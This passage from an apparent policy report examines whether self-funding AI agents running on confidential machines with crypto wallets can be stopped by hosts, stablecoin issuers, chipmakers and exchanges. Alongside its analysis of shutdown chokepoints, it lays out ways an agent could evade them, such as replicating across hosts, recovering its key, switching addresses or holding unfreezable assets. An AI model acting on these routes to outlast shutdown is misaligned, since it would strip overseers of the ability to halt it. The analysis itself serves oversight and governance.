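1. The provider starts a protected virtual machine (VM), a simulated computer that runs inside a physical one. The processor encrypts the VM's memory with a key that the provider can't read.
2. The processor computes a hash of the software it has loaded. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software.
3. The agent's program generates its wallet key inside the VM and keeps the private part there.
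4. The processor signs a report that contains the hash, and the program can add its wallet address. This signed report is the attestation.
5. An outsider checks the signature against the chipmaker's certificates and compares the hash with that of the published program. If both match, the outsider knows which program holds the key.

Attestation identifies the program but doesn't show that it is safe. An attestation is valid even if the published code lets the developer withdraw the wallet's money. It also doesn't cover a language model on another company's servers, which receive every prompt in readable form. An agent can avoid exposing its prompts this way by running an open-weight model on a GPU that supports TEEs, such as NVIDIA's Blackwell chips.

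| What the provider can do | Ordinary machine | Confidential machine |
|---|---|---|
| Read the memory and copy the wallet key | Yes | Normally no |
| Change the program without anyone noticing | Yes | Normally no |
| See how much computing and network traffic the job uses | Yes | Yes |
| Cut off the network connection | Yes | Yes |
| Switch off the machine or end the lease | Yes | Yes |

Researchers have broken particular trusted execution environments, sometimes by attaching equipment to the machine. As long as the protection holds, a provider can shut down the agent but can't seize its savings. A court that wanted the money would have to go elsewhere, for example to the issuer of the agent's stablecoins.

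The provider also has less evidence for deciding whether to end a job. It may see that a VM contacts a blockchain service every few minutes, but many ordinary programs do the same. A cautious provider could accept only VMs whose attestation proves they run approved software. It would then know more about a job than a provider on Akash learns from an order.

Confidential hosting costs more than the cheapest servers. EigenCloud's *Credits and Billing* lists a small machine with an AMD TEE for "sovereign" agents at $53.99 a month. A shared machine with the same nominal processor and memory but no TEE costs $29.99. At one cent per sale, an agent would need 180 sales a day to pay for the confidential machine, before buying any inference.

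### The Funding Agent

Autonomys' *An AI Agent That Manages Its Own Compute and Remembers Itself* describes the Funding Agent, a proof of concept by the team behind Secret Network, a blockchain designed for private computation. The agent runs on SecretVM, Secret Network's confidential hosting service. It generated its wallet's key inside the VM, and the wallet holds USDC on the Base blockchain.

Visitors talk to the agent through a chat page. The agent tells them that the conversation uses computing power and that they can send a small contribution. When its hosting credits run low, it moves USDC from the wallet to the VM's balance without waiting for anyone's approval.

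The Funding Agent is closer to self-funding than Levangie Labs' agents on Akash, because it holds the money and pays for its own machine. But its income comes from donations, and Autonomys gives no figures for them. Somebody also had to pay for the machine before the first visitor could contribute. Autonomys doesn't say who, though the Secret Network team is the obvious candidate.

The chat page uses a domain of SCRT Labs, the company that develops Secret Network. Secret Network's *SecretVM REST API for Agents (x402)* describes a server that also uses a SCRT Labs domain and lets agents pay for and create VMs. An agent signs each request with its wallet key and tops up its balance through x402. The instructions don't require a name, email address or password, so the operator may know the renter only as a wallet address. io.net, by contrast, requires an account.

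Still, each of these requests goes through one company's server, which could reject a particular wallet. The Funding Agent may use another route to top up its balance, but it also depends on SecretVM accepting its money and keeping its machine running.

Who can change the agent's software is less clear. Secret Network currently enables upgrades on every VM that an agent creates through this server. Whoever holds the right to upgrade could install a program that treats the wallet differently. The wallet that created the VM may hold that right, in which case the agent could control its own upgrades, but the instructions don't explain the arrangement. They also set the "skip_attest" option by default, which suggests that the service omits an attestation step unless the renter asks for it. Outsiders might still be able to check the VM separately.

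Autonomys' undated account of the Funding Agent is reasonable evidence that a program in a TEE can top up its own credits. It is no evidence that donations can keep such a program running, because Autonomys doesn't report how long the agent ran or what became of it.

### Spore.fun on Phala

*Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) studies Spore.fun, a larger experiment with real money. Marvin Tong and the team at Phala, a network that rents out confidential machines, launched it on 25 December 2024. Each agent issued a memecoin, a crypto token that people buy mostly to speculate, and promoted it on X. The token's treasury paid for the agent's computing.

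An agent whose token reached a total value of $500,000 could create offspring with slightly different settings. An agent that failed within a set period, such as 14 days, was supposed to destroy itself and leave its remaining money to a common treasury. Humans could trade the tokens and talk to the agents, but under the project's rules only an AI could create another AI.

Hu and Rong collected 17,214 posts by the original agent, traced transactions on the Solana blockchain and held two interviews with core developers. The transactions are public, but the account of what happened inside the machines comes largely from the developers.

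Speculators supplied most of the money. Hu and Rong don't say who paid for the original agent's machine before its token had buyers, but it was probably Phala's team. Phala both created the agents and hosted them on its own TEE servers, so the experiment can't show how an independent provider would treat such an agent.

The developers also kept changing the software. Traders known as snipers watched the wallets that funded new tokens and bought the initial supply as soon as an agent launched one. The developers responded by spreading the money across seven possible launches, which annoyed legitimate buyers. A later version tried several launches, abandoned any that attracted suspicious buying and published the token's address only when demand looked natural. These patches helped later generations survive, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that the agents operated on their own.

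Adam and Eve are two agents with identical code. When a developer proposed letting the public help design their offspring, Adam rejected the idea and Eve welcomed it. Tong then wrote a memo that set out separate rules for their descendants. Hu and Rong attribute the different reactions to the agents' separate memories and to chance, not to conscious preferences.

The TEE hid those memories from the host but didn't protect them from strangers on X. The agent stored every mention and reply, and trolls repeated insults until it began to echo them. X also controlled the agents' main source of publicity. It limits accounts to 2,400 posts a day, can suspend accounts it considers inauthentic, and requires a verified phone number for accounts that use its developer tools.

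The original agent had 13 descendants over four generations. By 18 May 2025, only the original was still alive. Its wallet held $114,072, and its token was worth $1.1 million in total. At EigenCloud's price, the wallet's balance would pay for a small confidential machine for about 176 years, not counting the cost of a model.

The token has since fallen 99.92% from its January 2025 peak, to a total value of about $61,600, according to CoinMarketCap's *Spore.fun price*. The page lists an all-time low on 21 November 2026 and about seven cents' worth of trading in 24 hours. If the agent held much of its wealth in its own token, it can't pay for much computing now. The price isn't evidence of whether the agent is still running.

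The agents used ElizaOS, an open-source framework whose developers had a separate token. According to The Block's *Eliza Labs founder declares native token 'dead,' winds down foundation* (2026), founder Shaw Walters said his team had used its remaining funds to settle a class action. He plans to concentrate on the open-source software. The lawsuit shows that the people behind a supposedly autonomous project can still be taken to court, though it didn't concern Spore.fun.

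### Why developers give up control

In *Trustless Autonomy*, Hu and colleagues examined why people build agents this way. They interviewed thirteen people who had deployed decentralised agents, for 60 to 90 minutes each, and recruited them by emailing known developers and asking for referrals. They also analysed ten public talks and panels, eight of them from a 2025 Ethereum summit. One researcher coded the transcripts for recurring themes, and the others reviewed the work.

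Most participants built or researched these systems, and some had founded companies that sell them. The study is therefore better evidence of what attracts developers than of how well the agents work.

Trust was the main attraction. Some participants thought software was less likely than people to cheat, and many distrusted centralised companies. One said investors trust an agent that holds its own private key because no human can sell off its assets. A developer in the study described an agent whose email and X accounts even he couldn't access.

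His description still allows for human control. The system he uses can give authority over updates to one key, a group of keys or a vote. If one person holds the update key, that person can end the agent's independence by changing its software.

Hu and colleagues point out that someone needs a way to halt a faulty agent, because language models make mistakes and outsiders can manipulate them, as the trolls did on Spore.fun. But a kill switch gives whoever holds it the control that the TEE was meant to remove. Without one, the developer has to trust the model's judgement instead of a human's.

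Responsibility is also unclear when developers, machine owners and token holders each control part of the system. One participant, a developer, said his team hadn't launched an agent's token, but "we control its liveliness, so legally we remain responsible for whatever it does". This is his opinion, not a court ruling, but it links liability to the power to keep an agent running, and a TEE doesn't remove that power.

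Participants suggested ways to keep some control, including human "counselors" who could veto risky actions. Andy Ayrey, who created the chatbot Truth Terminal, considered a charitable trust whose human trustees would oversee its assets. Hu and colleagues favour rules built into the infrastructure, such as a register of agents' reputations that lets networks restrict those that cause harm.

### The claim that nobody can stop them

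Hu and colleagues write that an agent can run forever if it keeps paying for its computing, and that its deployer can't shut it down. Two works of speculative design from August 2026 make similar claims. In *Afterlife Delegation Protocol*, Hu and Long (2026) imagine agents that carry out a dead person's wishes, and say today's infrastructure already supports agents with "no human able to reach in and stop them". Hu and Fangting describe infrastructure on which nobody can shut an agent down. Both works cite Spore.fun as an existing example.

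Spore.fun is a poor example. Hu, who co-wrote all these papers, reported with Rong in 2025 that its developers could terminate any agent at will with a kill switch. A developer in the interview study described one version, in which the TEE server stops running an agent if the agent's market value falls for two weeks.

The phrase "reach in and stop them" also combines two powers. A TEE can prevent the provider from reaching in, but the provider can still stop the agent by cutting the power, disconnecting the network or ending the lease, as Akash allows. Chipmakers design TEEs to protect a program's confidentiality and integrity, and don't promise that the host will keep it running.

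*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the two fields, distinguishes an agent's ability to make decisions from its ability to keep executing without outside control. Modern agents have a good deal of decision-making ability, but a wallet doesn't free their execution from outside control.

Hu and Fangting support their view with The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum. Halting it in 2016 required a disputed change to the whole network. Like Tornado Cash, The DAO is a poor comparison for rented machines, because a language model is far too large to run as a smart contract. One developer told Hu and colleagues in an interview that AI agents can't run on a blockchain and that a TEE is the only workable solution.

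Another participant thought a fully on-chain agent would be hard to stop but said most current agents fail when someone cuts off their data or API access. A provider can do this without ending the lease, by blocking the VM's connection to its model or to the service that sends its payments.

Hu and Long qualify their claim later in the paper, calling the blockchain "unstoppable in practice while contingent in principle". Their proposed agents would go dormant if the operator disappeared. The protocol is also only a design, since participants can draft and rehearse wills on its website but can't activate them.

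Stopping one machine may not be enough to stop an agent. Hyperdimensional predicts that future agents will be hard to stop because no single place will hold their weights. This protection comes from keeping copies on several hosts, whether or not the hosts use TEEs, but TEEs make a shutdown harder to verify. A participant in *Trustless Autonomy* said it is very difficult to prove that an agent has shut down irreversibly. A court can confirm that a provider has switched off one VM, but it may not be able to confirm that every other machine has lost access to the key.

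### What survives a shutdown

A shut-down agent can resume only if a new machine can obtain its program, memory and wallet key. The program is usually easy to copy, and the memory can be kept in outside storage. The key is the hardest to obtain, because the TEE is supposed to keep it from leaving.

| Where the wallet key is | After a shutdown | Who controls a restart |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the VM's memory | The key is lost, and nobody can spend the money | Nobody can restore the wallet |
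| On disk, encrypted for one chip | The same program can recover it on the same machine | The provider |
| With a key-management service | Another approved machine can obtain it | Whoever runs the service or approves the software |
| In a person's backup | That person can install it on a new machine | That person, who could also take the money |

Keeping the key in only one VM gives the strongest assurance that no human has a copy, but it also means an ordinary power failure could make the money permanently inaccessible.

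A key-management service avoids this by releasing the key to any machine that attests to the right software, but it adds another party that could refuse. If the service withholds the key, a running agent may not notice until it has to restart, and then it can't spend its savings. A court may be able to compel a single company that runs the service, but would have a harder time compelling several independent parties that each held part of the key.

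The Funding Agent stores every conversation on Autonomys' distributed storage network, and a new VM is supposed to read that history and continue. Autonomys doesn't explain whether the new VM would also get the old wallet key, which it would need to access the donated money. Secret Network's instructions mention persistent storage and a choice of key-management provider, so the key may be recoverable.

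Hu and Fangting argue that a bankrupt agent only freezes and that anyone can revive it decades later by adding money. This could work for a smart contract that is still on a blockchain. On a rented machine, a deposit to the old wallet wouldn't restart the agent if the provider had deleted the VM. Someone would have to rent a new machine and recover the key. Hu and Long propose a reward for anyone who does this. The rescuer would have to prove possession of the agent's memories and present a fresh attestation.

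### What chipmakers can revoke

Every attestation depends on a signature that outsiders can trace to a chipmaker, usually Intel, AMD or NVIDIA. The chipmaker builds a secret into each chip and issues certificates for the keys that sign the chip's attestations. Anyone verifying an attestation should follow these certificates up to the chipmaker's root key and check the chipmaker's list of revoked certificates.

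The companies also help determine which firmware (the low-level software that controls a chip) is acceptable. Intel publishes the security status of firmware versions for its TEEs. AMD ties an attestation key to both the chip and its firmware version. NVIDIA runs a service that checks attestations from its GPUs, though customers can also check them with their own software.

Revocation exists mainly for leaked keys and security flaws. Someone who extracted a chip's attestation key could sign a false report and make an ordinary machine look confidential. People might then send money to a wallet whose key the machine's owner could read. Once the chipmaker revokes the chip's certificate, anyone who checks the revocation list will reject the report.

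The VM keeps running after the chip's certificate is revoked, and the agent can still sign payments with its wallet key. Whether the agent notices the revocation depends on who checks its attestations. A customer who buys a crypto price for one cent probably won't check them, but a key-management service probably will. An agent could therefore run on a revoked machine for months and then lose access to its wallet at the next restart.

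Revocation is also poorly suited to acting against one agent. The chipmaker normally doesn't know which programs its customers run, and it can't revoke a single renter's VM. Revoking a chip's certificate affects everyone who relies on attestations from that chip, and rejecting a firmware version can affect machines around the world.

A US court can easily find all three companies, but ordering one to revoke a working chip's certificate because of what someone runs on it would be an unusual use of certificate revocation. Such an order might help if an attestation identified the chip but nobody knew where the machine was. If the court knows who has the machine, it can order that person to turn it off, which stops the job immediately, whether or not anyone checks a certificate.

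## Payment: stablecoin issuers, payment processors and exchanges

If someone switches off an agent's machine, the agent's savings stay on the blockchain and could pay for another. Several companies handle the money as it moves from the agent's customer to the bank that holds the node provider's earnings. They have no access to the machine, but they can leave the agent unable to pay for one.

### From a customer to a node provider's bank account

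Suppose a developer's program buys a crypto price from an agent for one cent through x402. The agent's server has to verify the payment before it returns the price and a receipt. Cloudflare's *Agentic Payments*, a guide for programmers, explains that a seller can avoid connecting to a blockchain itself by leaving verification and settlement to a processor, which x402 calls a facilitator. The agent is the seller here, but it is the buyer when it pays for its own server.

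The table follows the money if the agent then rents a GPU on Akash.

| Step | Who handles the money | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| The customer pays in USDC | A facilitator, if the agent uses one | Refuse to process the sale |
| The agent saves the USDC | Circle, as issuer | Block the agent's address |
| The agent exchanges USDC for AKT | An exchange company or a smart contract | A company could refuse the trade or hold the money |
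| The agent burns AKT for credits, which pay for the lease | Akash's blockchain | Validators could act together, but no company can freeze the credits alone |
| The provider sells the AKT it has earned | Usually an exchange company | Identify the provider and hold its coins |
| The exchange sends dollars | The provider's bank | Identify the provider and freeze the account |

The agent may be known only by its wallet address throughout the payment process, but the provider must give someone its name to get dollars into a bank account. The route is shorter on io.net because the agent sends USDC directly to the address on the company's bill.

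#### What the processors check

A facilitator's basic task is to confirm that the payment is valid. Cloudflare's guide includes no step where the facilitator checks who the buyer is, and it advertises that buyers need no existing account with the seller.

A facilitator could still check wallet addresses against a sanctions list. US companies have good reason to do so, since US sanctions law applies to them regardless of what x402 requires. But the check would catch an agent only if the government had already listed its address, and most self-funding agents have done nothing that would get them listed.

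Sellers can also screen payments themselves. Circle offers developers a tool that denies any transaction involving an address on the developer's own blocklist. A compute seller that used it could refuse payments from a wallet that had caused trouble before. As with providers on Akash, somebody first has to link the wallet to an agent.

A facilitator's refusal would hurt an agent less than a block by Circle, because x402 lets a seller verify payments without a facilitator. The Machine Payments Protocol, a similar system that Cloudflare also supports, accepts stablecoins and, through Stripe, cards. A card payment involves a card company and usually a person's name, so an agent that relied on cards would need a sponsor.

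### How Circle blocks an address

An agent with a wallet key can sign a USDC transfer, but USDC's own program also has to accept it. *Nach dem Binance-Hack*, a German news report by F-NEWS, explains that Circle can blocklist an address, after which the program rejects the transfer even if the signature is valid. Circle doesn't need the key or the device that stores it, so keeping the key in a TEE doesn't protect the agent from blocklisting.

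Under Circle's access denial policy as of April 2024, a blocked address can't send or receive USDC, and Circle can't block only some of an address's tokens. An agent whose address is blocked therefore loses access to any USDC saved there and can't collect USDC from new sales at that address.

Circle's block applies to an address, so an agent that is still running could create a new address and start earning again from zero. Circle would have to find out about the new address before it could block it. A block also doesn't affect money the agent has already spent. On Akash, for example, it wouldn't end a lease the agent had already funded.

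#### What Circle knows about the holder

Circle's *USDC Terms* divide users into those who have a Circle Mint account and those who only hold the token. Users in the second group are not Circle's customers. An agent that earns USDC from strangers is in this group, and Circle may know nothing about it except its address and public transactions.

To redeem USDC for dollars with Circle, a holder has to open a Mint account and pass identity checks. An agent can't do that for itself, but it doesn't need to as long as others accept its USDC. Circle's terms also require every USDC holder to be at least 18. The terms were clearly written for people, and a lawyer might argue that the holder of an agent's USDC is whoever set the agent up.

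Circle's terms give it more freedom to block addresses than its 2024 policy does. Under the terms, it may block an address that it decides, "in its sole discretion", may be associated with illegal activity or a breach of the terms. The policy allows a block only in response to a threat to the USDC network itself, such as a stolen key for issuing tokens, or to comply with a law or order from an authority with jurisdiction over Circle. If Circle follows the policy, it can't block an address just because someone complains that an agent is running unsupervised.

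#### What the holder can do

Under the policy, Circle may lift a block once the authority confirms that its order no longer applies, or once a security incident is over. The holder's main remedy is therefore to persuade the court or agency behind the order. A program can't appear in court, so a person would have to come forward to claim the money, which would reveal their identity to investigators.

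### The Tornado Cash freeze

In August 2022, the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) sanctioned Tornado Cash. According to crypto.news, OFAC said criminals had used the service to launder more than $7 billion in cryptocurrency since 2019. The Block's *Circle freezes USDC funds in Tornado Cash's US Treasury-sanctioned wallets* reports that Circle confirmed it had blocked the addresses on OFAC's list.

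One of these addresses was Tornado Cash's USDC pool, a smart contract that held many users' deposits together. Because Circle can't block individual tokens, it had to block the whole pool, including deposits by people with no connection to any crime. *Seizure of Frozen Crypto Wallets on Circle*, a page on a criminal defence lawyer's site, puts the amount at more than 75,000 USDC.

Tornado Cash's program kept running on Ethereum, but the blocked USDC could no longer move. Similarly, an agent whose USDC was blocked could keep running and signing USDC payments, but they would fail. The freeze didn't affect ether or any other currency that Circle doesn't issue.

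After a sanction ends, Circle's policy requires formal confirmation before it restores a blocked address, and even then Circle only "may" restore it. An agent could run out of money to rent GPUs while it waits.

### Faster and larger freezes in 2026

On 29 October 2026, hackers took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange. Financial Express' *Binance hack* reports that most of the money moved within about 20 minutes. An executive at TRM Labs, which traces cryptocurrency for investigators, told EconoTimes that Circle and Tether, which issues the largest stablecoin, USDT, then blocked roughly $2.4 billion within about an hour (*Tether and Circle Froze About $2.4 Billion in Binance Theft Funds*, 2026).

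The total later rose to $2.7 billion. Mint's *US Details $2.7 Billion Freeze After North Korea's Binance Hack* reports that the US Justice Department had obtained court authority to seize or restrain $1.2 billion of it. Thompson (2026) reports in *DOJ Seeks Forfeiture of $1.1B in USDC Tied to Binance Hack* that by 25 November the department was asking for permanent forfeiture of more than $1.1 billion in USDC.

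A stablecoin issuer can act within an hour if the victim is a large company and the police are involved. Issuers and police are unlikely to treat a self-funding agent as urgently, because its wallet may hold only a few dollars and a prosecutor would first have to identify which law it had broken.

Adrian reports in *Bitget-Hack* that after a theft from another exchange, Bitget, Circle and Tether by contrast blocked only about $318,000 of an estimated $387 million, or less than 0.1%. The thief had exchanged most of the stablecoins for ether within minutes. The blocked address also held about 170 ether, which neither issuer could freeze.

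### Criticism of Circle

#### Too slow

On 1 April 2026, hackers stole more than $270 million from Drift Protocol, a trading service on Solana. They converted much of it to USDC and moved about $232 million to another blockchain through Circle's transfer system, according to the security firm PeckShield, cited in Finance Magnates' *Circle Defends Limited Role in $285 Million Crypto Hack, Citing Legal Boundaries*. Customers complained that Circle could have stopped the transfers as they happened.

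Two days later, the crypto investigator ZachXBT alleged that Circle had done too little in fifteen cases since 2022 involving a combined $420 million or more. Circle's chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, responded that the company can freeze a wallet "at the direction of law enforcement or the courts" (Gizmodo, 2026). He also said that a private company would face a "moral quandary" if it froze money at its own discretion (Fortune, 2026).

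Circle's *When Open Systems Are Tested* (2026) presents the company's restraint in freezing funds as protection against arbitrary or political interference. It also asks lawmakers for a safe harbour that would shield issuers from liability if they acted sooner. Finance Magnates reports that legal experts also see a liability risk in freezing without an order, so Circle's concern has some basis.

ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, reports that New York prosecutors wrote to US senators to complain that Circle refuses to freeze tokens at the request of police without a court order. A Milwaukee County detective said he had seen more than a dozen cases in which Circle declined to act or the court order came too late.

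In Wisconsin, Circle froze about 381,000 stolen USDC as soon as a court ordered it to. A later warrant ordered it to invalidate those tokens and issue new ones to the sheriff. Circle replied that it was technically unable to do so and that the court lacked jurisdiction. Prosecutors then charged the company with a misdemeanour, which Circle called meritless. New York prosecutors suspect a financial motive, since Circle earns interest on the dollars behind frozen tokens, but ICIJ also reports that Circle has reached a general agreement with federal prosecutors on compensating victims.

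Tether freezes tokens more readily than Circle. It sometimes freezes USDT at police request before any court case has begun, according to EMM Legal's *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?*, and it can destroy the frozen tokens and issue replacements. Spark's *Stablecoin Blacklisting*, citing the security firm BlockSec, reports that Tether blocked 4,163 addresses in 2025 alone. Circle had blocked about 372 from USDC's launch to early 2026, according to AMLBot's *Circle Froze 16 Business Hot Wallets*. An agent that saves in USDT therefore risks a faster freeze, with less chance that a judge reviews the request first.

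#### Too broad

In March 2026, a week before the Drift theft, Circle blocked 16 wallets that belonged to unrelated businesses. It was following an order from a sealed civil case in New York, so the owners couldn't easily find out what they had supposedly done. AMLBot reports that one of the addresses was a bridge, a contract that many people use to move tokens between blockchains.

ZachXBT called Circle's freeze of 16 USDC wallets potentially the most incompetent he had seen in more than five years of investigations. The Block's *Circle unfreezes one of 16 blacklisted USDC wallets following backlash* (2026) reports that Circle restored one wallet, holding about 131,000 USDC, a day after the story broke. Circle hadn't publicly explained the freeze at that point.

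Both criticisms arise because Circle largely leaves the decision to freeze a wallet to courts and authorities. It may therefore wait while thieves move money, and then obey an order that names the wrong wallets. This policy gives a harmless agent some protection from Circle, but much less from a plaintiff who persuades a judge to include the agent's address in an order.

### What the GENIUS Act requires

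The GENIUS Act, which became US law on 18 July 2025, limits who may issue stablecoins for payments in the United States. It requires issuers to be able to carry out a "lawful order" against their tokens. In April 2026, two Treasury offices, OFAC and the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), proposed rules under which such an order could require an issuer to seize, freeze or destroy tokens or to prevent their transfer.

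Orrick's *FinCEN and OFAC Propose Rule for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* (2026) explains that under the proposal, issuers would have to check customers only in the primary market, where people deal directly with the issuer. They would also have to be able to block and freeze stablecoins in the secondary market, where holders pay each other. An agent that earned its USDC from customers would be in the secondary market, so Circle would need the power to freeze its money but wouldn't have to find out who was behind it.

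An order wouldn't need to name the holder either. According to WilmerHale's *Treasury Announces Proposed Rule to Implement the GENIUS Act’s Requirements* (2026), the issuer would have to act only if it could identify the token or wallet with "reasonable particularity". A wallet address should normally be enough. This would help investigators who have found an agent's wallet but not its creator.

The proposal could also affect the Wisconsin dispute. If issuers must be technically able to obey orders to destroy tokens, Circle could hardly keep answering that its software doesn't allow this. Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) note that the proposal doesn't define "burn", the usual word for destroying a token, so its meaning is partly open to dispute.

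By November 2026, only some of the rules under the GENIUS Act were final. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued its rule on 21 October, and it takes effect on 18 January 2027. It mainly covers reserves, redemption, capital and supervision. Mayer Brown's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rulemaking* (2026) lists the rules on money laundering, sanctions and customer identification among those that were still proposals on 5 November.

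The OCC rule also separates holders from customers. Someone who receives a stablecoin from a third party becomes the issuer's customer only by buying from the issuer directly or asking it to redeem the token. The OCC wanted issuers to be able to identify their customers readily. Its definition doesn't determine who counts as a customer under anti-money-laundering law, so FinCEN could still adopt a different one, though its own proposal takes a similar approach.

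### Money that no issuer can freeze

Stablecoin issuers can block only their own coins, so an agent can avoid this control by using other assets. Bitcoin has no issuer that can block addresses, and each server in the EternalSeedBox experiment held its own bitcoin. Circle has no power over AKT or Akash's compute credits. The Bitget thief used the same limit by switching to ether.

The objection is correct about money already in the agent's wallet, but not for every marketplace token, since the Render Network Foundation can freeze RENDER. Avoiding stablecoins also exposes the agent to changes in the token's price. An agent that keeps a month's rent for an RTX 4090 in AKT holds about $259 worth. If AKT falls from $1.14 to $0.90, the same tokens pay for less than 24 days. An agent whose income barely covers its costs could lose its machine this way even if no one freezes its funds.

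Customers and sellers also limit an agent's choice of currency. Agents sell mainly through x402, where customers usually pay in USDC, and io.net also requests payment in USDC. An agent could hold USDC only briefly by converting it to another currency after each sale and back before each payment. A freeze would then affect little of its money, but each conversion costs money and involves whoever carries out the exchange.

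#### Exchanges

F-NEWS points out that an exchange can refuse to release bitcoin it stores for customers, even though nobody can block bitcoin on its own blockchain. After the Binance theft, Ari Redbord of TRM Labs told EconoTimes that further recovery depended on finding the money at exchanges in time for authorities to secure it.

An exchange that pays dollars into a bank account will usually know whose account it is, because the transfer needs a recipient. This helps identify the people around an agent, such as a creator who withdraws its profits, more than the agent itself. An agent that spends everything on its own computing may never need dollars.

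#### The node provider's need for ordinary money

Node providers need dollars or another national currency because electricity companies and landlords rarely accept AKT. If an exchange threatened to close a provider's account over one renter, most providers would probably drop the renter, because one small agent's rent is worth less to them than the account.

An exchange would have trouble connecting a provider's AKT sales to an agent that rented from it. On Akash, the agent's coins never reach the provider, and the exchange sees only a provider selling AKT that it may have earned from dozens of renters. To find the agent, the exchange would have to look up the provider's leases on the blockchain, and it has no reason to do that until an investigator asks.

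#### Public records

Bitcoin, ether and AKT transfers leave a public record. After the Binance theft, the analytics firm Elliptic counted more than 20,000 wallets and at least 65,000 transactions within a week, according to Mint. Investigators could trace much of this activity even though the hackers were trying to hide it. Recovering the money was harder, and they were still pursuing the unfrozen funds weeks later.

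A self-funding agent that pays the same marketplace every few days from one wallet would be much easier to trace. An investigator can use the payment record to identify the company that received the money, but not whoever wrote the agent's instructions.

### Identity schemes for agents

Some companies want agents to carry credentials that sellers can check before accepting payment. They call this "know your agent", after know-your-customer checks. The identity-checking company Vouched developed one such scheme, KYA-OS, and gave it to an industry group in March 2026. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* describes it as an open standard that any seller could adopt.

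An agent with full KYA-OS support has a digital identifier and a signed credential recording what someone has authorised it to do. In early demonstrations, a shop could check which agent was buying, which human it was buying for, and whether that person had given permission. The scheme has three levels. The first relies on existing login systems, the second adds signed credentials that can be revoked, and the third adds audit records that nobody can alter.

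Revoking an agent's credential would give the person behind it another way to stop its purchases, provided that sellers check the credential each time. But an agent with no human behind it has nobody to issue the permission. It could create its own identifier with little more than a cryptographic key, but a seller would then know only that the same agent had come back.

*Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026) describes a similar system, MolTrust, which Kroehl's company runs. Its credentials can include a spending limit, permitted hours and an expiry date. If a purchase breaks the limits, the system records a signed refusal, but the seller or operator that relies on the credential decides whether to act on it. Agents evidently don't need credentials to find sellers. The paper cites one marketplace where 69,000 bots had made 165 million transactions worth $50 million, about 30 cents each, without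 any shared system of this kind.

Kroehl reports that Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from January 2026, calls for every agent to have a verifiable digital identity, but Akash, io.net, SecretVM and Dispersed don't ask for an agent credential in their published instructions. Dispersed does require a human renter's name and address, which would help a court more than an identifier the agent made for itself.

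## The datacenters and hosting companies behind the nodes

A node provider often doesn't own the building where its machine runs, and it may not own the machine either. Some providers put their own servers in a datacenter and pay for space, power and a network connection (colocation). Others rent whole servers from a hosting company and offer them on the marketplace. In both cases, a company that has no dealings with the agent can cut off the machine the agent runs on. Whether the agent can then find another machine depends partly on how many other server owners and datacenters supply the marketplace.

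### Akash's providers and GPUs

Akash has about 60 active providers and a few hundred GPUs. These figures come from Messari's averages for the first quarter of 2026, summarised in TokenPost's *Akash Activates Burn-Mint Model to Link Compute Demand With AKT Value*, and from Akash's public data for June, reported in an investor's blog post, *Akash Network AKT* (2026).

| Period | Active providers | GPUs | GPUs in use | Source |
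|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025, average | 63 | About 786 | About 197 | GPU figures calculated from percentages in TokenPost |
| First quarter of 2026, average | 58 | 334 | 84 | TokenPost |
| 23 June 2026 | 61 | 249 | 119 | *Akash Network AKT* |

The number of providers hardly changed, but the number of GPUs fell by about two thirds. AMBCrypto (2026) also counted 61 active providers around May. TokenPost reports GPU utilisation of 33.7% for the first quarter, but 84 GPUs in use out of 334 is 25%. The higher figure seems to be the ratio of GPUs in use to idle ones.

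Akash claims more than 1,000 GPUs for 2025. That total may include every GPU that joined at some point, since the average for the last quarter was well below it.

These counts don't show whether a renter can get a machine. Nanos, Nishball and Patel tried to rent GPUs on Akash for *Akash Network*, an undated review for the research firm SemiAnalysis. They couldn't get an H100 or the newer H200, and after a few hours no provider had bid to rent them an RTX 4090. They concluded that Akash, with its "supposed 64 active providers", was basically not ready for any workload. This was only one test, and other renters do get machines through thousands of leases a month, though many of those leases may not involve a GPU.

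In March 2026, io.net advertised 10,000 GPUs, about 40 times Akash's count in June, although fewer than 10,000 are probably active on a typical day. io.net's architecture guide doesn't show how much of this supply depends on any one owner or datacenter.

### Overclock Labs as a source of supply

Overclock Labs has arranged much of Akash's GPU supply with money from the community pool, so the network's sixty providers may not be sixty independent owners. *Provider Incentive Pilot 3*, which Akash Network (2025) put to AKT holders in September 2025, lists 808 GPUs under earlier contracts that cost about $10.3 million and ran for nine to twelve months on average.

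Several agreements that kept GPUs on Akash Network were about to expire in early 2026. Akash's *PIP3.5* warned that GPUs in demand would leave the network unless the pool paid to keep them. These expiries probably explain much of the fall in the table. The proposal requested money to rent 120 datacenter GPUs for twelve months, at hourly rates of $1.50 for an H100, $2.00 for an H200 and $0.82 for an A100. Overclock Labs already had contracts for 32 smaller GPUs.

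If all 152 were online in June, they made up about 61% of the 249 GPUs on Akash. This is a rough estimate because the dates differ, and it measures how much supply one company arranged, not the largest provider account's share. The company's share of the GPUs in use may have been higher. Akash Network's *PIP Spot and Reservation Revenue Share Proposal* (2026) puts utilisation of the subsidised GPUs at 72% in May. At that rate, the 120 datacenter GPUs would account for about 86 of the 119 GPUs in use in June.

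Overclock Labs also finds customers for these GPUs and collects the revenue from their leases. It therefore probably runs the provider accounts or can instruct whoever does. A renter who avoids its website by paying from a wallet may still get a GPU that Overclock Labs rents. The company could probably end a job on those machines, though it can't do so on machines run by independent providers.

The proposals don't name the companies that supply the GPUs. An investigator could check Akash's public provider records, which can include entries for "datacenter" and "host", according to Akash Network. These entries may be wrong or missing. In mid-2026, Akash Network's developers said the lack of a trustworthy sign of a provider's authenticity was still a problem to solve.

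The twelve-month contracts also make the supply unstable. If Overclock Labs doesn't renew them in 2027, an agent could lose its machine because a subsidy ended, and many other renters would be looking for a replacement at the same time.

### Hetzner and the Solana validators

A hosting company can quickly remove a whole category of customers. In November 2022, the German host Hetzner did this to customers who ran validators for the Solana blockchain on rented servers.

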